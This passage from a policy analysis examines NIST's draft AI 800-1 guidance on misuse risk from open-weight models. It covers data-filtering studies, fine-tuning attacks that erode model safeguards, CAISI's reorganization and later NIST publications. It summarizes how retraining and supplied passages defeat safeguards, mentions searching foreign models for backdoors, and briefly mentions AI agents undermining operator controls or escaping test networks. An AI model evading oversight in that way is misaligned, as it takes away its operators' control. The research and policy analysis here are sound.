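These results help explain why OpenAI's filter had so little effect. The company roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model still performed about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant text.

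There are several reasons not to rely on filtering alone:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. No defence that they tested withstood a combination of this and further training. They noted that if attackers can easily find such passages, a model that repeats them adds little.
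- The models had 6.9 billion parameters, fewer than the guidance's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. Larger models may behave differently.
- The tests measured knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and not the ability to help someone carry out an attack. Even the choice of questions was difficult: always choosing the longest answer to the original set gave a score of 46%, when random guessing would give 25%.
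- The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. That is a demanding test by academic standards, but a well-funded attacker could afford much more.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly help, and it often increased the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

Later work has both extended and questioned these findings. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced the models' performance on tasks involving viruses much more than on other tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is an encouraging sign that filtering could work for the biological AI models that the Johns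 Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the guidance to cover.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed in short training runs that the filtered model's resistance could largely disappear. They argued that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly. Their runs lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and they repeated each only three times. Their results give good reason to doubt that filtering guarantees resistance, but do not show that it is useless against a longer attack. They could check the earlier claim on the same models because O'Brien and colleagues had published the weights, which is an example of how openness helps safety research.

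Even a safeguard that works as intended may only delay an attacker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard keeps all 20 ransomware groups from using a downloaded model for six months, after which one of them defeats it and shares the result. Over three years the added damage is

2.5 years × $22.5 million = $56.25 million,

compared with $67.5 million without the safeguard. That is a reduction of only 17%. The API safeguards in the earlier example prevented 75% of the added damage. To achieve the same over three years, the open-weight safeguard would have to hold for 27 months.

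The calculation assumes that attackers share their work and that nothing else changes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and highly motivated attackers are the greater concern. A safeguard that stops only careless or unskilled users may still prevent a good deal of harm. Open models take about six months to catch up on cyber tasks, so a six-month delay would roughly double the time defenders have to prepare.

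On present evidence, work before release can only partly replace monitoring and withdrawal. The case for relying on it is strongest when tests show that even a deliberately retrained model adds little to what attackers can already do, as with gpt-oss, and weakest when a model has a dangerous capability and the developer depends on safeguards to contain it. *Beyond the Binary* supports building safeguards into open models but describes the methods as early-stage, and Casper and colleagues treat resistance to modification as an unsolved problem.

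Independent teams would produce better evidence if they spent months, not hours, trying to defeat the safeguards on large models. Their tests would have to include cybersecurity, where harmful and useful knowledge are hardest to separate. Developers could also check their old predictions. OpenAI predicted in August 2025 that gpt-oss would add little risk, so researchers could now look for attacks in which criminals used it and ask whether other models would have worked as well. The second draft recommended such comparisons for earlier models. Researchers still couldn't see private use, so finding few such attacks would support the prediction without proving it.

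### Whether voluntary guidance binds in practice

SIIA feared that lawmakers would turn NIST's recommendations into requirements, while the Federation of American Scientists thought voluntary guidance was too weak to replace regulation. Both could be right at different times, since guidance that companies ignore at first may matter later, when a legislator or judge needs a standard.

In the second draft, the institute leaves developers free to choose their own methods. It also suggests that they align their transparency reports with commitments they have already made, including the voluntary commitments to the White House and those made in Seoul. A company might therefore follow much of the guidance because of another commitment.

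A developer whose practices match AI 800-1's recommendations has not necessarily adopted the guidance. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI did several things the draft recommends: it fine-tuned the model to improve its performance, compared it with existing models and had outsiders test it. But the paper cites OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework and no NIST document. The first draft of AI 800-1 had already cited that framework, so OpenAI's practices may have influenced the guidance more than the reverse.

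Developers also have other standards to choose from. Tse and colleagues base their framework's stages and danger limits on an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. They use the international standard IEC/ISO 31010 to identify risks, and they cite recommendations from the Chinese standards body TC260. This matters because the leading open-weight models in the UK institute's tests came from Chinese companies. An American law based on NIST's guidance might apply to such a company if it did business in the United States, but it could not recall weights already downloaded elsewhere.

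None of this shows whether any law, contract, court filing or company framework has cited AI 800-1. Each type of citation would be evidence of a different kind of practical force, with different consequences for open-weight developers.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Likely effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | A provision that names AI 800-1 or copies one of its practices | Could require monitoring that the developer cannot carry out |
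| Contract | A customer's clause that requires a supplier to follow it | The developer could negotiate exceptions or refuse the contract |
| Court case | A filing that uses it to define reasonable care | The developer might have to justify its decision to publish the weights |
| Company framework | A public promise to follow particular practices | Customers and employees could compare the developer's conduct with its promise |

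A citation alone would be weak evidence that the guidance binds developers in practice, because a law might mention it as background and a company might cite it without changing anything. Stronger proof would require a case in which a developer ran an additional test, delayed a release or lost a contract because of the guidance. Such decisions usually happen in private, so even a company that follows the guidance closely may leave little public evidence of it.

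## What became of the guidance after the institute was reorganized

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 came out. NIST then collected comments on the draft, and less than five months after the revocation, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it new tasks. No formal decision to finalize or withdraw AI 800-1 has come to light since then, so it appears to remain a draft.

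### The revocation and the open consultation

The revocation on 20 January 2025 removed the presidential instruction that had led to the first draft. It also ended companies' duty under the order to report red-team results to the government. Three days later the president signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

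The first draft fell within that review because the institute had written it to carry out section 4.1 of the old order. But the review did not withdraw anything by itself, and NIST had other grounds for continuing. The second draft had also cited the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which the revocation did not cancel. And NIST kept its functions under statute, so it could still publish voluntary advice on misuse.

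The consultation stayed open after the revocation. NIST updated its page on the second draft 15 days later, on 4 February, and still invited comments until 15 March. The Institute for Security and Technology sent its letter on 14 March, under the docket number from January. However, NIST may no longer have intended to finish the guidance, since an agency may let a comment period run simply because nobody has decided to cancel it.

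Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025. Press reports that month described plans to dismiss up to 500 recently hired NIST employees. The institute probably had many of them, since it was founded only in November 2023. NIST had not announced a final version of the guidance in its news by 22 April 2025, the memorandum's deadline for guidance on dual-use models.

### What the June 2025 statement kept and dropped

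Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept much of the old mandate. CAISI stayed within NIST and remained industry's primary government contact for testing AI systems. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also keep writing guidelines and best practices, so the department had not ruled out a final version of AI 800-1.

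However, the department described those guidelines as ways to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", which means protecting them from intruders rather than preventing misuse. A ransomware group can misuse published weights without breaking into anything. CAISI could therefore fulfill its task on guidelines by working on the subject of Objective 3 and leaving most of the other objectives alone.

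The department also narrowed the list of harms. The 2024 memorandum had called for guidance on the harassment and impersonation of individuals, and both drafts covered child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The 2025 statement mentions none of these. In it, the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

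The word "demonstrable" recalls the International Center for Law & Economics' 2024 request that the institute concentrate on demonstrable harms or marginal risk. It suits tests of finished models better than it suits the early parts of AI 800-1. A developer can demonstrate that an existing model finds software flaws, but under Objective 1 it also had to estimate what a model would do before anyone had built it.

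The department also wanted CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and their adoption, search those systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, are part of this work. The department did not mention AI 800-1 or open weights in the statement, or explain what would happen to the institute's unfinished guidance.

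### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider and because people with sensitive data may not want to send it to one. It let developers decide whether to release weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

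Like the plan, AI 800-1 left the release decision to developers, but its drafts advised them on what to find out before deciding. The plan contains no test for judging when weights are too dangerous to publish. It also departs from NTIA's 2024 recommendations, which supported open models but called for monitoring them and being ready to restrict them.

The plan gave CAISI a substantial role in testing, calling for it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. NIST said the president had assigned the center to collaborate with leading American developers. The plan also covered how to respond when AI systems fail. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST and CAISI staff, quoted its call to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in both the public and private sectors. NIST was to lead that work with the AI and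 cybersecurity industries.

NIST issued guidance under this part of the plan in October 2026. The guidance overlaps with Objective 6, on responding to information about misuse, but starts from system failures rather than deliberate misuse.

### The status of the drafts

The best evidence on the drafts' status is NIST's list of news about the institute and its successor, CAISI. In a copy from 24 November 2026, the latest item that visibly concerns AI 800-1 is the release of the second draft. A final version would very probably have appeared there, since the list includes fairly minor announcements, such as CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

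NIST's news list is good evidence that the agency did not publicly finalize the guidance, but weaker evidence that it never withdrew the draft. The list shows only the opening words of each item, and an agency may remove a draft without issuing a press release. NIST opened both consultations through the Federal Register, so a notice there could record a decision that is missing from the list.

A March 2026 copy of NIST's page on the second draft still invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. This suggests that nobody had maintained the page, not that NIST had reached a decision. Digital Policy Alert, an independent tracker of technology policy, lists the close of the consultation as the last event in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. Under that date, it classes the guidance as "processing consultation".

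An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, calls the guidance "an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025" but gives no source. The update is dated March 2026, yet it describes a comment period that had closed a year earlier as still open. Without confirmation from NIST, it is poor evidence that anyone was working on the guidance in August 2025.

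Developers can still use the draft, and following a final version would also have been voluntary. When the institute released the second draft, it explained how it had responded to the first round of comments, but nobody has publicly answered the second round. NIST has since published an overview of the replies to a separate CAISI request for information, but its news list shows nothing comparable for the letters of March 2025. The unanswered comments include the Center for AI Policy's request for examples of deployment at different levels of openness and the Johns Hopkins center's proposal to measure safeguards within uplift studies.

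The text is also ageing. The appendix on cyber misuse, for example, predates the joint British and American tests of open-weight models in 2026.

### What CAISI published instead

After AI 800-1, which covered how developers should manage misuse, NIST continued the series with guidance on how to evaluate AI systems. CAISI released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2 at the end of January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can run and score. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI advises evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result.

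The advice in AI 800-2 is close to the advice on tests in Appendix C of the second draft, but narrower. Smith says benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well when a person takes part or the task keeps changing. Uplift studies and red-teaming both depend on people. AI 800-2 is therefore much more helpful for the cheaper tests that a developer might run first than for the tests that come closest to real misuse.

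NIST AI 800-3 concerns the statistics of evaluation. NIST summarized its argument as being that evaluators get more valid results if they explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing them. An invented example shows why this could matter for a decision about release. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking puzzles. There is no doubt about its score on those puzzles, but a developer usually wants to know how the model would do on similar puzzles that it has not tried. If the 100 are a random sample of a much larger set, the standard error is

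√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = about 0.049,

so the success rate on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. A company that requires identity checks for any model with a success rate above 65% could not tell from this test whether the rule applied. It would need more puzzles, or a rule that allowed for the uncertainty. The second draft's advice to match capabilities to mitigations depends on distinctions of this kind.

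NIST AI 800-4 identifies current post-deployment practices and challenges, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. A third-party profile of the agency, titled *NIST*, dates it to 6 March 2026 and calls it an analysis of gaps in post-deployment monitoring. It is useful groundwork for Objective 6, but it does not give developers a set of practices to follow.

According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the October 2026 publication recommends ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before AI agents resume work, and notifying the government.

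These practices apply when an AI agent undermines its operator's controls during training or evaluation without being instructed to. The advice on incidents in AI 800-1 mostly concerned models already in use. An open-weight developer can follow the new practices as fully as a closed one, because it still controls the model before publication and can shut it down. The practices, as summarized here, would not help the developer respond to a criminal who uses a copy of the model after publication.

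The table compares the subjects of these publications with the seven objectives.

| Objective of AI 800-1 | Closest later publication | Is there a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse | None in NIST's news list | No |
| 2. Plan how to manage the risk | None in NIST's news list | No |
| 3. Protect against unauthorized access | Related work on the security of AI agents, but nothing evident on protecting weights | No |
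| 4. Measure the risk | AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 | Yes, for automated tests |
| 5. Manage the risk before deployment | None in NIST's news list | No |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse | AI 800-4 and the October 2026 practices | In part |
| 7. Provide transparency | Advice on reporting in AI 800-2, and on notifying the government in the October practices | In part |

CAISI has kept the subjects that suit a measurement agency and left out those that require judging how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, a company wants to publish a model that ransomware groups might use. AI 800-2 could help the company run and report its hacking puzzles, and the October practices could help if an agent escaped its test network. Neither would help it decide whether $22.5 million a year of added damage was too much, or whether to offer the model through an API first. The second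 draft is still NIST's most relevant document on those questions.

### CAISI's role in 2026

CAISI took on more practical work in 2026. It agreed to support evaluations of AI systems during procurement, under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. It also began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST directed its consortium of outside organizations towards AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

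Procurement could give this work more influence over companies than AI 800-1 had. A developer can ignore voluntary advice without immediate consequences, but one that wants to sell to the government has a reason to do well in its tests. This influence would mostly reach companies with federal customers and would have little effect on a developer that only posts its weights online.

In the autumn the center's name changed again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" to the extent the law allows. The order did not immediately change what the government regulated or tested, because it applied the new term to the technologies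 already covered by the legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The center's leadership and independence are more serious concerns. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials said anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

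According to the same report, the center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. The stop was not complete, since the October incident practices came out after those questions began and NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released on 14 August. A halt to reports on American models would still matter a good deal, because outsiders would lose an independent check on what the developers publish about themselves.

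The center is not currently well placed to finish AI 800-1, which would require biological and cyber specialists, a director willing to defend it, and a decision about how much advice to give on open weights. TechRadar reports that the president has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to consider some related questions. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches.

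### Correction of overreach or loss of shared practice

In the June 2025 statement, Lutnick presented the reorganization as a correction. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name the standards. If he meant AI 800-1, his description was inaccurate, because both drafts were voluntary.

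A better argument for his position comes from SIIA's worry in 2024 that legislators would turn NIST's advice into requirements. A legislator or judge has less reason to rely on an unfinished draft from a reorganized office than on a final NIST publication. Leaving the guidance unfinished therefore makes that less likely, but it also leaves the text without clear exceptions for open-weight developers.

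Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw more continuity, welcoming the June 2025 announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he attributed this to bipartisan support for the institute's work. He was largely right about testing, which CAISI kept and expanded, but not about advice on planning and deployment, as the comparison with the seven objectives shows.

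In an opinion piece published the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) saw a continued commitment to standards but a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI was to uphold national security standards, but those standards were not to limit innovators. The contradiction is easier to resolve for measurement than for risk management, because a center can publish a test result without telling a company what to do about it, while guidance on deployment has to tell a company when to hold back a model.

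Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* saw a larger change, describing "a sharp ideological divergence" from the old institute. By November 2026, the critics quoted by the Associated Press were less concerned about the center's mission than its independence. They feared the White House might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

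None of these people discussed AI 800-1 by name, so the argument that abandoning it was a loss has to rest on what the drafts would have done. Companies already had their own safety frameworks, and there is little sign that the drafts changed any company's behavior. A final version could have added a common list of records, so that outsiders could compare companies' threat profiles, test results and reasons for release. This would have been particularly useful to the businesses and researchers who download open-weight models.

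That gap became more noticeable in September 2026 when, at the White House, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments to internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight. The audits resemble the independent scrutiny in Practice 7.2, which the institute included in the first draft but dropped from the second. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. An auditor who wanted a federal checklist for misuse risk would still have to start from a draft that NIST last revised in January 2025.
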